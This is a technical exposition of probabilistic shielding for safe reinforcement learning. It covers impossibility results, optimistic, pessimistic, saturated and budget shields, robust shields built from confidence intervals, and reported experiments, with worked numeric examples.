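If the agent takes the fatal action with probability l in the left room and r in the right room, its risk is (l + r)/2, so the policy is safe exactly when l + r ≤ 1. One safe policy takes the fatal action only in the left room, and another takes it only in the right room. A policy that always takes it in both rooms breaks the rule in every run.

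Suppose a shield is strongly permissive. It allows the first policy, so it lets through the fatal action in the left room. It also allows the second policy, so it lets through the fatal action in the right room. An agent following the third policy has the same history and proposes the same action as one following the first policy in the left room or the second policy in the right room. The shield cannot distinguish them, so it lets the fatal action through in both rooms, and the risk is 1. A strongly permissive shield therefore cannot be strongly safe.

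More memory would not help, because the shield already has the full history of the run. The missing information is the action the policy would have taken in the room the agent did not enter. The threshold limits the risk over all possible runs, but the shield observes only one of them.

The argument extends to every threshold ν strictly between 0 and 1. Let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2, and let the first move now lead to each room with probability x, straight to a breach with probability ν − x, and otherwise to the harmless end. The risk is then ν − x + x(l + r), which is at most ν exactly when l + r ≤ 1, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

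The two-trip robot runs into the same problem if ν = 0.12 and it goes short or long in corridor1 with probability ½ each. If it then goes short in corridor2 only after going long in corridor1, its total risk is 0.118. If it goes short in corridor2 only after going short in corridor1, its total risk is 0.1148. Both policies are safe. A robot that always goes short in corridor2 has a risk of 0.154, which is above the limit, even though each of its runs could also come from one of the two safe policies.

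Heck and colleagues state a general lemma that if a shield allows a set of policies, it also allows any policy whose histories could each have come from some policy in that set. When ν = 0, this does no harm, because combining risk-free policies gives a policy that is also risk-free. When ν > 0, combining policies can add up risks that were acceptable separately.

### Assuming the best or the worst elsewhere

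A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the branches it cannot see. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible in all of them. It keeps a running total of the *incurred risk*,

Σ p_k · (Q_min(x_k, d_k) − V_min(x_k)),

where x_k is the k-th product state on the path, d_k is the choice made there, and p_k is the probability of getting that far along this path. Q_min(x, d) is the average of Q_min(x, a) over the actions in d. Each term measures how much riskier the choice was than the safest one, weighted by how likely the situation was. The shield lets choices through as long as the total stays at or below ν − V_min(x₀), where x₀ is the initial state. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

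For the two-trip robot at ν = 0.12, the limit is 0.12 − 0.0396 = 0.0804. Going short in corridor1 uses 0.118 − 0.0396 = 0.0784 of it. Going short again in corridor2 would add 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.072 and exceed the limit, so the shield blocks it. If the robot goes long in corridor1, it may go short in corridor2, which uses 0.98 × 0.08 = 0.0784. ProbShield makes the same decisions.

They are correct because a robot that never tosses a coin has decisions left to make in only one branch. If the robot does toss a coin, the running total in corridor2 reaches 0.0752 after the short way and 0.0784 after the long way. Both are within the limit, so the shield lets the robot go short in both cases, at a true risk of 0.154.

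A policy's excess risk over the minimum is the sum of these terms over all branches. The running total includes only the branch the agent is in, so it can never exceed the policy's true excess. The optimistic shield therefore never interferes with a safe policy, which makes it strongly permissive. Its safety guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that the choices along any one run agree with some safe policy. The overall risk can be far above the threshold. With ten equally likely rooms instead of two and ν = 0.1, the shield would let the agent take the fatal action in every room, and the risk would be 1.

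The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the branches it cannot see. It adds up how much safer the agent's choices have been than the worst available ones, and lets the agent choose freely once this total reaches V_max(x₀) − ν. For the two-trip robot, the threshold is 0.19 − 0.12 = 0.07. Going long in corridor1 contributes 0.19 − 0.118 = 0.072, so the robot may then take any action in corridor2. Going short first contributes nothing, and the shield blocks it, although short then long would be safe. In the five-state example, the shield blocks the fatal action in both rooms.

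This shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive. Weak permissiveness means that it interferes only when the agent's choices so far could also have come from an unsafe policy. Heck and colleagues describe this approach as "guilty until proven innocent" and the more permissive one as "innocent until proven guilty".

The δ rule can fail even the weak versions. It blocks an action with risk ν if a harmless action is available, even in a model where no policy is unsafe. If the lowest possible risk is already ν, the rule can allow an action with a higher risk, after which no behaviour meets the threshold.

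### Saturated shields

A strongly safe shield is *saturated* if allowing any further policy would make it lose strong safety. The five-state example has a saturated shield for every number p between 0 and 1. It permits the fatal action with probability up to p in the left room and up to 1 − p in the right room. (The paper's formula puts the second limit on the harmless action, evidently by mistake.) With p = 1, the agent may do anything in the left room but must never take the fatal action in the right one. With p = ½, the limit is ½ in both rooms.

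Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every finite MDP and every threshold. For models with loops, the proof relies on the axiom of choice, so it does not show how to compute one. They also show that the optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield allows it.

No saturated shield is more permissive than another, so the designer needs some information about the agent to choose between them. For example, the shield with p = 1 is as permissive as a safe shield can be, but if all the reward lies in the right room, it keeps the agent from getting any reward.

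### Building a shield from logged choices

One source of information is a record of what the agent tried to do. Heck and colleagues start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, and go through a list of logged pairs, each made up of a history and the choice proposed there. For each pair, the program

1. provisionally permits that choice after that history, together with the choices that led there;
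2. computes the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow, working backwards from the longest histories and using V_min wherever the log ends;
3. keeps the addition if this risk is at most ν, and drops it otherwise.

Suppose the log of the two-trip robot contains "short in corridor1", then "short in corridor2 after short", then "short in corridor2 after long". The program keeps the first entry because the worst case is 0.118. It drops the second, which would raise the worst case to 0.19, and keeps the third because long then short also gives 0.118. The finished shield allows both short then long and long then short.

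For the robot with the coin, the shield depends on the order of the log. Permitting the short way in corridor2 after one outcome of the coin keeps the worst case below 0.12, but permitting it after both outcomes raises the worst case to 0.154. The shield therefore permits it only after the outcome that comes first in the log. Every intermediate shield is safe, and for each finite log there is a saturated shield that makes the same decision on every logged pair.

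The online version needs no log. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, and after each episode it adds the actions the agent proposed, so that they are allowed from the next episode on. It therefore blocks a new risky action the first time, even if the action is harmless overall.

Updating the shield during the episode would avoid that refusal but break the guarantee. In the five-state example, when an agent reaches the left room, its fatal action would be checked and added at once, because the right room is still empty in the record. The same would happen to an agent that reaches the right room. Each run ends with a safe shield, but the shield depends on which room the agent reached, and the overall risk is 1.

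A memoryless shield permits actions based on the current state, not the history. It needs less data and storage, but in a given state it has to permit the same actions whether the robot took the short route or the long route earlier.

### What the shields let through

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four models. In the corridor task, the agent crosses slippery cells next to a pit. In the power management task, the agent serves as many requests as it can before a battery runs out. The two drone tasks, on grids of 13×8 and 21×15 cells, have fixed obstacles and a zone where other drones may hit the agent's drone. Every model has at least one policy with no risk.

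Three agents acted in each model. The greedy agent was trained to maximise reward without regard to safety, the timid agent was trained on rewards altered to favour caution, and the random agent picked actions uniformly. The comparison measures the agent's risk under the shield and the share of its choices that the shield left unchanged in the first 50 steps. Most figures come from model checking, but those for the online shield are averages of three simulations of a million steps each. The offline shield used a log of a million steps of the agent's behaviour.

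The table lists the share of allowed choices, then the risk, for the greedy agent at ν = 0.2. The additive δ-shield limits the difference between an action's risk and the lowest possible risk, not their ratio.

| Task (number of states) | Risk without shield | Absolute | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (15) | 0.125 | 2%, 0 | 74%, 0.125 | 94%, 0.125 | 97%, 0.125 | 74%, 0.125 |
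| Power management (797) | 0.479 | 77%, 0 | 100%, 0.479 | 87%, 0.062 | 91%, 0.097 | 92%, 0.155 |
| Drone, small grid (1,859) | 0.240 | 21%, 0 | 100%, 0.240 | 54%, 0.160 | 66%, 0.200 | 24%, 0.054 |
| Drone, large grid (87,000) | 0.912 | 16%, 0 | 92%, 0.139 | 73%, 0.197 | 74%, 0.200 | 16%, 0 |

On the small drone grid, the absolute shield allows 21% of the agent's choices and the online shield 54%, at a risk of 0.160. The additive δ-shield allows all of them and leaves the risk at 0.240, above the threshold. In power management, the additive δ-shield has no effect at any threshold tested. Even at ν = 0.01, the risk stays at 0.479, while the online shield reduces it to 0.010 and still allows 79% of choices. On the large drone grid, the additive δ-shield stays within the threshold, though it doesn't guarantee this, and allows more choices than any shield with a guarantee.

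The original δ rule behaved exactly like the absolute shield in all 36 combinations of model, agent and threshold, as it must when the lowest risk is zero. The pessimistic shield behaved almost the same way. The optimistic shield allowed nearly every action, and on the large drone grid the random agent still had a risk of about 0.78 at a threshold of 0.01.

The gain in allowed choices over the absolute shield depends heavily on the threshold ν. For the greedy agent on the small drone grid, the absolute shield allows 21% of choices, while the offline shield allows 66% at ν = 0.2, 26% at 0.05 and 22% at 0.01.

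Lack of data also limits these shields. On the small drone grid, the timid agent has a risk of only 0.014 without a shield, so a shield does not need to interfere at ν = 0.05. The offline shield still blocks about 14% of the agent's choices, and exactly as many when the threshold is raised to ν = 0.2, probably because many histories never appeared in the log. The random agent seldom repeats a history. For that agent on the same grid, the offline shield is no more permissive than the absolute one, while the memoryless shield allows 81% of choices at ν = 0.2.

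The share of allowed choices is an imperfect measure. In the corridor, 2% is one step in fifty, which suggests that the shield allowed one action and the agent then kept proposing the same refused action. The paper reports no rewards, and the agents did not learn under the shield, so the table does not show how much more reward an agent would earn under a more permissive shield.

The shields are fast enough at this scale. Across the four models, the absolute shield handled 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300 and the online shield 700 to 1,800, including simulation time. The online shield slows down with longer episodes, falling on the small drone grid from 2,200 queries per second with ten-step episodes to 300 with 200-step ones. The shields built from data needed up to about 430 MB of memory, while the others needed at most 14 MB.

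### Why budget shields escape the theorem

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues described their budget shield as "sound and optimal", meaning that every policy it admits is safe and that it admits every safe policy. Taken at face value, this contradicts the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues from the same year.

The two results are about different kinds of shield. In the five-state example, an agent under a budget shield takes the only available action at the start and also announces a budget for each room. The two budgets must average at most 0.5. Under a policy that takes the fatal action in only one room, the agent announces 1 for that room and 0 for the other. Under a policy that takes it in both, the agent would have to announce 1 for each, and the shield would reject this before the agent entered either room.

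The announcement supplies information that an action filter lacks: what the agent would do in the other branch. It also determines a saturated shield, because an agent that announces p and 1 − p may take the fatal action with probability up to p in the left room and 1 − p in the right one, exactly as the shield with that value of p allows. A designer who cannot tell where the reward lies thus leaves the choice of p to the agent.

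"Admits every safe policy" therefore means that, with the exact minimum risk, an agent can carry out any safe policy if it announces suitable budgets. Heck and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the shield must recognise a safe policy from its actions alone.

The theorem applies again when something other than the agent sets the budgets. For example, the equal-margin program of Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues depends only on the history and the proposed action. In the five-state example it gives each room a budget of 0.5, so it interferes with both safe policies that concentrate their risk in one room.

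### The price of announcing a budget

An agent must know its own risk in every branch to announce budgets that fit its policy. A learning agent can acquire this knowledge along with the policy, but a finished controller that only outputs actions cannot provide it, and neither can a human operator. A shield built from logs suits these two better because it needs only the proposed action from them.

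The agent must also keep to the budgets it announced. If it gave its whole budget to the left room, it cannot take a risk in the right one, even if it discovers on arrival that the reward is there. A learner therefore has to correct its budgets whenever its policy changes. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall acknowledge that the larger sets of states and actions may make learning slower than with other safe algorithms.

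Another way to supply the missing information is to give the shield access to the policy. If it can query the agent in every state, it can compute the policy's total risk before the run begins, leave a safe policy unchanged and replace an unsafe one with the safest policy. The shield is then both safe and unrestrictive, because its input is the entire policy. This method uses the exact check of a finished policy as a filter, and it has the same limits.

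No published experiment compares the two kinds of shield. Heck and colleagues mention ProbShield as related work but do not use it as a baseline. The papers on budgets report rewards and violations but not how often the shield intervenes.

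## When the probabilities have to be learned

ProbShield and the shields of Heck and colleagues rely on the true transition probabilities. Engineers usually have only estimates, and an estimate can be too low by chance.

Suppose the engineers of the two-trip robot know that both corridors behave alike, and try each way 20 times. "Short" leads to the office with probability 0.1, so with probability 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 the robot never drifts there in 20 tries, and the estimate is 0. A shield built on this estimate allows "short" on both trips even at ν = 0, although the true risk is 0.19. "Long" produces at least one drift in 20 tries with probability about one third. If that happens when "short" has produced none, the estimates rank the two ways in the wrong order, and a shield that falls back on the safest action sends the robot the short way.

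After twenty tries without a drift, the true probability of a drift is at most about 0.14 with 95% confidence, since 0.861²⁰ ≈ 0.05. This is the same calculation as for episodes without a breach.

For a threshold of ν = 0.12, this limit is too weak. If neither way produced a drift in 20 tries, each crossing could still have a risk of 0.139, and two crossings a risk of 1 − 0.861² ≈ 0.26, so no shield can guarantee the threshold. The engineers need 47 tries without a drift to bring the risk for two crossings below 0.12.

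### An interval for every transition

Robust shielding, a method by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, replaces each estimated probability with an interval and guards against the worst values inside it. Suppose action a has been taken N times in state s and led to state s′ k times. The method then uses the Clopper–Pearson interval for P(s, a, s′), computed from k, N and an accepted error probability τ.

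- At the upper end, the chance of seeing s′ at most k times in N tries is exactly τ/2. If k = N, the upper end is 1.
- At the lower end, the chance of seeing s′ at least k times is exactly τ/2. If k = 0, the lower end is 0.

The interval has at least a 1 − τ chance of containing the true probability. With τ = 0.05, it runs from 0 to 0.17 for no drifts in 20 tries and from 0.012 to 0.317 for two drifts. The upper end of 0.17 is higher than the earlier 0.14 because the error probability is split between the two ends.

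A shield needs all its intervals to be correct at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of ψ intervals fails is at most ψτ, so an overall confidence of 0.95 requires τ = 0.05/ψ. In the two-trip building, only the two ways out of each corridor have more than one outcome, which gives ψ = 8 and τ = 0.00625. The interval for no drifts in 20 tries now reaches 0.25. The number of tries needed to reach the same upper limit grows only with the logarithm of ψ, so a million transitions instead of eight would require about three times as many drift-free tries.

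### Risk under the worst probabilities

A model in which each state and action has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over next states is a robust MDP. It describes a game in which the agent picks actions and an adversary picks a distribution from the set. The risk update becomes

B(β)(s, q) = min over actions a of [ max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · β(s′, q′) ],

where q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and violating states keep the value 1. As before, a function β with B(β) ≤ β is an upper bound on the minimum risk, now whatever the adversary does.

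With intervals, the inner maximum is easy to find. The program first gives every next state its lower limit. It then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous state and moving to the next most dangerous when a state reaches its upper limit. For example, suppose an action breaks the rule with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2, leads to a state of risk 0.1 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, and leads to a harmless state with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7. The lower limits add up to 0.65. Of the remaining 0.35, 0.15 goes to the breach, which raises its probability to 0.2, and 0.2 goes to the state of risk 0.1, which raises its probability to 0.4. The worst-case risk is 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24.

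The adversary is stronger than the real world because it can choose different probabilities in the same room depending on the automaton state. In the real building, the chance of drifting does not depend on whether the robot has washed. This extra freedom can make the shield stricter than necessary but never less safe.

### Budgets and confidence

The budget rule changes in the same way. The average of the next budgets, written v_a because they may differ between actions, has to stay within the current budget y even under the worst distributions:

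Σ d(a) · max over μ in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) · v_a(s′, q′) ≤ y.

If every interval contains the true probability, the true probabilities are among the adversary's options, and the earlier induction shows that the risk of the whole run is at most ν, even during training. This bound is not guaranteed if any interval misses the true probability.

The confidence level of 0.95 is the chance that the collected data yield a valid shield, and the threshold ν limits the risk of a breach in each run under a valid shield. For one data set and one run, the chance of a breach is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.95ν. At ν = 0.01 this is about 0.06, most of which is the 0.05 chance that the data yield an invalid shield.

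The two-trip robot illustrates how much data the method needs. Assume that the observed drift rates match the true probabilities. With 200 tries of each way in each corridor, including four drifts on the long way, the worst-case minimum risk is above the 0.12 threshold, so no shield exists. With 250 tries and five drifts, a shield exists. With 20,000 tries, the worst-case risk of going short then long is still 0.126, so the shield allows "short" in corridor1 only with probability up to about 0.92. The true risk of going short then long is 0.118, which is so close to the threshold that the robot needs roughly 330,000 tries per way and corridor before it can always take one short trip.

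The robot can make all these tries without carrying samples, because a clean robot is just as likely to drift and is allowed to enter the office. If it carried samples on every try, it would break the rule about 79,000 times. Whenever a rule forbids an event only after some other event, engineers can collect data in automaton states where the event is harmless. This is impossible with a rule like "never step on a bomb", because the event is never harmless.

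Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues also bound the reward that the agent loses through uncertainty. For total undiscounted reward between −B and B and an exact β, the loss is at most

2B · ηH / (κ + ηH),

where η is the largest total variation distance between a true distribution and any distribution in its set, H bounds the expected number of steps until the rule is either broken or can no longer be broken, and κ is the gap between the threshold and the worst-case minimum risk. For the robot with 20,000 tries, η is about 0.006, H is 6 and κ is about 0.075, so the bound is 0.65B, far more than the robot actually loses. The general formula for H is useless in practice. With 21 product states and a smallest probability of 0.02, it gives more than 10³⁷ steps.

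### Transitions that never occurred

No amount of data can prove that a transition is impossible. Even if the robot has gone from lab1 to corridor1 in all 1,000 tries, the interval for the probability of a jump from lab1 to the office still has an upper end above 0. The adversary would use such jumps everywhere, so the designer needs information beyond the data.

The designer can either know the graph, meaning which transitions exist, or know a number p_min such that every existing transition has probability at least p_min. In the second case, if the lower limits on the probabilities of the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, less than p_min is left for any other transition, so the designer can rule out further transitions with the stated confidence.

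The second option takes many more tries. In the two-trip building, p_min is 0.02. Without the graph, ψ is |S|²|A| = 7² × 2 = 98, and the engineers need 410 tries to confirm that an action with one observed outcome has no other. For "short", which has two outcomes, they need about 11,000 tries to make the interval for the drift narrower than 0.02.

### Experiments with robust shields

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues compared a shield that used the true probabilities, one that used point estimates, and two robust shields, one given the graph and one not. They drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action from a simulator and set the overall confidence to 0.95.

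| Environment | Variants | Required safety |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | limit on the number of fast refills; limit on a danger level that rises and falls at random | 0.5; 0.5 |
| Colour bomb, 15×15 grid | no bombs; after a bomb, reach a medic cell within ten steps and stay there one more step | 0.5; 0.99 |
| PAC-MAN, 7×10 maze, one ghost | normal moves; slippery moves | 0.95; 0.5 |

With few samples, the intervals were sometimes too wide for any shield to meet the threshold, for example in slippery PAC-MAN. Wherever robust shields existed, their measured safety met the requirement. The reward earned with robust shields rose with the number of samples and came close to that of the shield that used the true probabilities. The shield that used point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety at small and moderate sample sizes.

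The experiments measured safety coarsely, with 15 evaluation episodes for each policy and three random seeds. If all 15 are safe, the probability of staying safe is at least 0.82 with 95% confidence. That meets the requirement of 0.5 in four of the tasks, for which 12 safe episodes would be enough. Fifteen episodes cannot confirm the 0.95 or 0.99 that the two strict tasks require, because a policy that breaks the rule in 5% of its runs gets through 15 episodes without a breach almost half the time. Even 45 safe episodes across the three seeds would show only about 0.94. The case for the robust shield in those two tasks therefore depends on the theorem.

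The first media-streaming task is also a weak test of estimation. Its rule only counts the agent's own fast refills, and that count involves no chance, so a wrong estimate of the random data flow does not affect the risk.

The engineers collected all the samples from a simulator that could start from any state, so nobody was at risk. The guarantee covers the simulator, and it carries over to the real environment only if the probabilities there also lie within the intervals.

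### Other sources of data

Robust shielding needs its data before training starts. Other methods learn from the agent's own experience or from recorded data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the shield as the agent explores. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* does the same without a known graph. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed data set. ProSh, the model-free version of the budget shield, learns an estimate of future cost instead of a model.

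| Method | What the designer has to know | When a guarantee starts | Who bears the risk during data collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | the graph or a minimum probability | before the first training episode, for the whole run | nobody, if the data come from a simulator |
| Adaptive shielding, Brorholt and colleagues | the graph and the unsafe states | after the first update with enough data, for single actions, and only with one type of interval | the agent and its surroundings |
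| *Automata Learning meets Shielding* | which observations matter for safety | no fixed point; the models improve with data | the agent and its surroundings |
| Offline shielding, Galesloot and colleagues | the graph and the unsafe states | before deployment, for single actions | whoever ran the earlier policy |
| ProSh | nothing about the dynamics | from the first episode, but with a margin that depends on an unknown error | the agent and its surroundings |

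RECREG's learned modes, which estimate either the probabilities or the risks during training, also leave the early risk with the agent.

### Relearning the model during training

In the automata-learning method, the first shield allows every action. After a set number of episodes, a program arranges the recorded traces as a tree, in which traces with the same beginning share a branch. It merges nodes whose continuations do not differ statistically, and the frequencies on the branches become the transition probabilities. The program then computes a relative shield with a limited horizon on this model, and the shield restricts the agent in the next round. The experiments used slippery grid worlds, where the later shields prevented many violations. But the frequencies are point estimates with no margin for error, so a drift that never occurred in the data has probability 0 in the model.

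Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows the graph, and they use intervals for the transition probabilities. Their shield puts a fixed limit of θ = 0.05 on each action's risk over the next h = 100 steps. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within 0.01 of the lowest. A robust shield calculates risk from the worst probabilities in the intervals, and an optimistic shield uses the best. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks it and the optimistic one allows it.

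A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to relax it, because at first the shield cannot distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one and may block both. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and take a random action with probability 0.05 at each step, or about five times in a 100-step episode. When they limited the random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent missed better routes in two of five environments.

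In the first 1,000 episodes, before the first update, the robust shield relies mostly on its fallback rule, because every action seems unsafe. If all actions seem equally unsafe, the fallback rule blocks none of them.

The experiments used five small environments, with 202 to 2,000 states each, and 100 runs per setting. The default version updates the shield every 1,000 episodes.

| Environment | Task | Final reward | Unsafe episodes of the final policy |
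|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | keep a vertical distance from another plane | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Antlion | walk around a predator that pulls the agent closer | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | reach goals without falling into holes | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | choose between a safe road and a lucrative one | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity | visit checkpoints near a gravity well | 8.27 | 3.9% |

In the gravity task, 99.2% of the unshielded agent's final episodes were unsafe, compared with 4.5% for an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. That shield allowed a reward of 19.86, more than twice the adaptive shield's. In the aircraft task, the adaptive shield's unsafe rate of 8.3% exceeds θ, because θ limits only what is possible after each action, not the risk of a whole run. The robust shield kept this agent on a familiar route, because states with less data seemed more dangerous even where they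 were safer.

The horizon mattered most at the crossroads, where each road takes 100 steps. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the lucrative road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, it always took the safe road. Updating more often did not consistently help. With an update every 250 episodes, the share of unsafe episodes rose to 12.9% for the aircraft and 9.7% for the antlion.

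The default intervals in these tests are not guaranteed to contain the true probabilities. They average an initial interval with the observed frequency, and the initial interval counts as much as five to ten observations. Its influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the error of an estimate shrinks only with 1/√N, so with plenty of data the intervals become too narrow. For example, if an interval of almost 0 to 1 with a weight of ten is updated once with 2,000 tries of "short", its upper end falls below the true probability of 0.1 in about one case out of four.

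The alternative intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality and do have a guarantee, but they need more data, and the shield built on them sometimes remained too strict. Their error probability of 0.1 applies to a single estimate, so over nine updates the union bound allows a total error probability of up to 0.9.

### Shields from a fixed data set

Hospitals and factories may have records of past decisions but no way to experiment. Galesloot and colleagues start from such a data set, which an earlier baseline policy produced. They compute intervals with Hoeffding's inequality, which puts the same margin

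√( ln(2/τ) / (2N) )

around every estimate, whatever its value. This is simple but wasteful for rare events. For no drifts in 20 tries and τ = 0.05, the upper limit is 0.30 instead of 0.17. For no drifts in 2,000 tries, it is 0.030, about 16 times the Clopper–Pearson limit.

The shield allows an action if, under the worst probabilities, the agent has a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one. With confidence 0.9 in the experiments, every allowed action also meets this limit in the real environment. This guarantee doesn't account for past risk, so it has the same gap as any fixed limit on single actions. It also requires at least one sufficiently safe action in every state. If a state has none, the program uses the actions closest to the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds.

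The learner then improves on the baseline policy with an existing method called SPIBB. For any action that rarely occurs in the data, SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability of taking it, because there is too little evidence to change it. This assumes that the baseline is safe. Galesloot and colleagues drop this assumption by also removing the blocked actions from the baseline and dividing their probability equally among the allowed ones.

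The tests covered four benchmarks, with 1,000 repetitions each. The shielded versions did better than the unshielded ones on small data sets, and their results mostly converged on large ones. In a PAC-MAN maze with about 118,000 states, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded policies from small data sets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. The study uses rewards, which are negative only for unsafe states, as an indirect measure of safety and does not compare the probability of a violation with θ.

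Data from a careful baseline is safe to collect but contains little information about actions the baseline rarely takes. If the earlier robot almost always chose "long", the interval for "short" is wide, and the shield blocks "short" whether or not it is dangerous.

### Estimating future cost without a model

ProSh's learned estimate, Q_b(s, a), is the lowest expected discounted cost that seems possible after action a in state s. Without a model, the agent cannot list the possible next states and assign budgets to them. It therefore attaches one budget y to the chosen action, and the program adjusts it after the move:

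new budget = y − Q_b(s, a) + Q_b(s′),

where Q_b(s′) is the discounted lowest estimate in the new state. If the estimates are exact, the average of the new budgets equals y minus the cost of the step. Take the two-trip robot with a cost of 1 for a breach and no discounting. If it goes short in corridor1 with a budget of 0.12, it reaches wash1 with 0.12 − 0.118 + 0.02 = 0.022, almost exactly ProbShield's budget.

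However, the agent cannot save its budget for a particular next state. Like the equal-margin program, ProSh gives both rooms of the earlier example the same budget, so the agent loses half the reward when only one room offers a high reward. This is consistent with the theorem that ProSh preserves the optimum in deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible next state.

If Δ is the largest error of Q_b over all states and actions, the expected discounted cost of every shielded policy is at most

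budget + 2Δ/(1 − γ).

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the second term is 200Δ, so an error of 0.05 is enough to double a budget of 10. The bound holds from the first episode, but Δ is largest at the start, and computing it requires the true costs. The second term grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the theorem does not bound the probability of ever breaking a rule. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli suggest starting with a smaller budget as a safety margin.

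ProSh was tested on six simulated robot tasks with continuous movements, using three random seeds for each. Its average cost stayed below the cost limit throughout training in the two tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in the two where the robot circles within a boundary. In the two tasks where the robot has to reach a goal past hazards, its cost came closer to the limit, and two algorithms with higher costs earned more reward. PPO-Saute, the only other method that stayed safe in most tasks, usually earned less reward than ProSh.

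### Knowledge from before the data

An agent that must stay safe from its first step needs some knowledge before it has any data. In 2020 Hasanbeig and colleagues gave the agent limited knowledge of its own dynamics and let it explore only a region judged safe from that knowledge, the "safe padding". The region grows as the agent learns, which they compare to a trainee pilot who lifts a helicopter slightly off the ground and lands it at once, then hovers a little longer each time. The theoretical results hold in the limit of infinite training.

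A known upper limit on the probability of slipping serves the same purpose and can be used directly in the robust risk update. Suppose the manufacturer guarantees that the robot drifts on the long way with a probability of at most 0.04. The risk of going long twice is then at most 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, so a shield for ν = 0.12 exists before the first trip. If the designer knows nothing about "short", its interval runs up to 1, and the shield allows it in corridor1 only with probability up to about 0.045 until tests show that it is safer.

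## Large, continuous and partly observed problems

The methods described so far need the risk, or a bound on it, for every product state. There are |S| × |Q| product states, where S is the set of world states and Q the set of automaton states, and either set can be too large to list.

### How large the product becomes

In Kupferman and Vardi's doubly exponential worst case, a formula of length n may need about 2^(2ⁿ) automaton states, which is over four billion for n = 5. The automata in published experiments are far smaller. The sample rule takes three states, the first Seaquest rule takes five, and a deadline of k steps takes k + 2. Deadlines give large automata when the steps are short. In *ProbGuard*, Wang and Wei (2025) check traffic rules for a simulated car in steps of 100 milliseconds, so a ten-second deadline spans 100 steps. Their automaton has 103 states, one more than it needs,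 and the extra state gives the car one step too many to respond. The state counts of separate rules multiply, so three deadlines of 30 steps each have 32³ = 32,768 combinations of automaton states.

The world model usually causes more trouble, because every moving object multiplies its size. On a 10×10 grid, one robot has 100 positions. A robot and three other vehicles have 100 million joint positions, and a robot and five other vehicles have 10¹², so a table with one eight-byte number per state would fill eight terabytes. Koenighofer and colleagues write in their survey that the best shielding methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. They are referring to the PAC-MAN work of Jansen and colleagues, who looked only ten steps ahead and solved the model in pieces.

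### A smaller model of the facts that matter

Jansen and colleagues shrank their PAC-MAN model by leaving out the dots. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues state when a designer may merge world states in this way. Any two merged states must

- have the same label and the same available actions;
- lead to each merged group with the same probability under every action (or, if the probabilities are uncertain, with the same sets of possible probabilities).

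The groups then form a smaller MDP, called the quotient, from which the designer builds the product and the shield. The limit ν still holds in the full world, even if the agent uses the omitted details to choose its actions.

The second condition is easy to violate. For example, a robot may have to leave a corridor through door A or door B, with a wet patch equally likely to be in front of either. The robot drifts into the office with probability 0.2 at the wet door and never at the dry one. A model whose states omit the patch gives each door a risk of 0.1, so at ν = 0.12 the shield accepts either. A robot that sees the patch can then always take the wet door, with a risk of 0.2.

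The designer can restore the guarantee by giving both doors the range from 0 to 0.2 and using the worst case. But then the computed minimum risk is 0.2, so no shield exists for ν = 0.12, and the designer might give up on a task that a robot could do without risk by looking for the dry door.

A guarantee about reward needs a further condition, which Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues call conditional determinism. Each history of the small model, including the actions, must fit at most one history of the full world. Leaving out the dots in PAC-MAN meets this condition if their layout is fixed, because the player's path determines which dots remain. The bonus days in the earlier example break it, because the small model has the same history on both kinds of day. As a result, at ν = 0.12 the shield never lets the robot go short twice.

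Adding the kind of day to the small model solves the problem but doubles the model's size. The robot can then assign a budget of 0.19 to bonus days and 0.05 to the others, which averages 0.12. For each random detail that affects only reward, the designer has to choose between a larger model and a possible loss of reward.

### Looking a few steps ahead at run time

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) avoids building the whole model. Its method computes during the time when the agent has no decision to make, such as while walking down a corridor.

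1. When the robot sets off, the program lists the states it could be in at the corridor's end, with every position that other vehicles may have reached by then, and all states within h steps after that.
2. For each way on from there, it computes the lowest probability of a breach within this small model. Each state carries a count of the steps taken, so the model has no loops and one backward pass is enough.
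3. It applies the δ rule of Jansen and colleagues, so the safest way always remains open.

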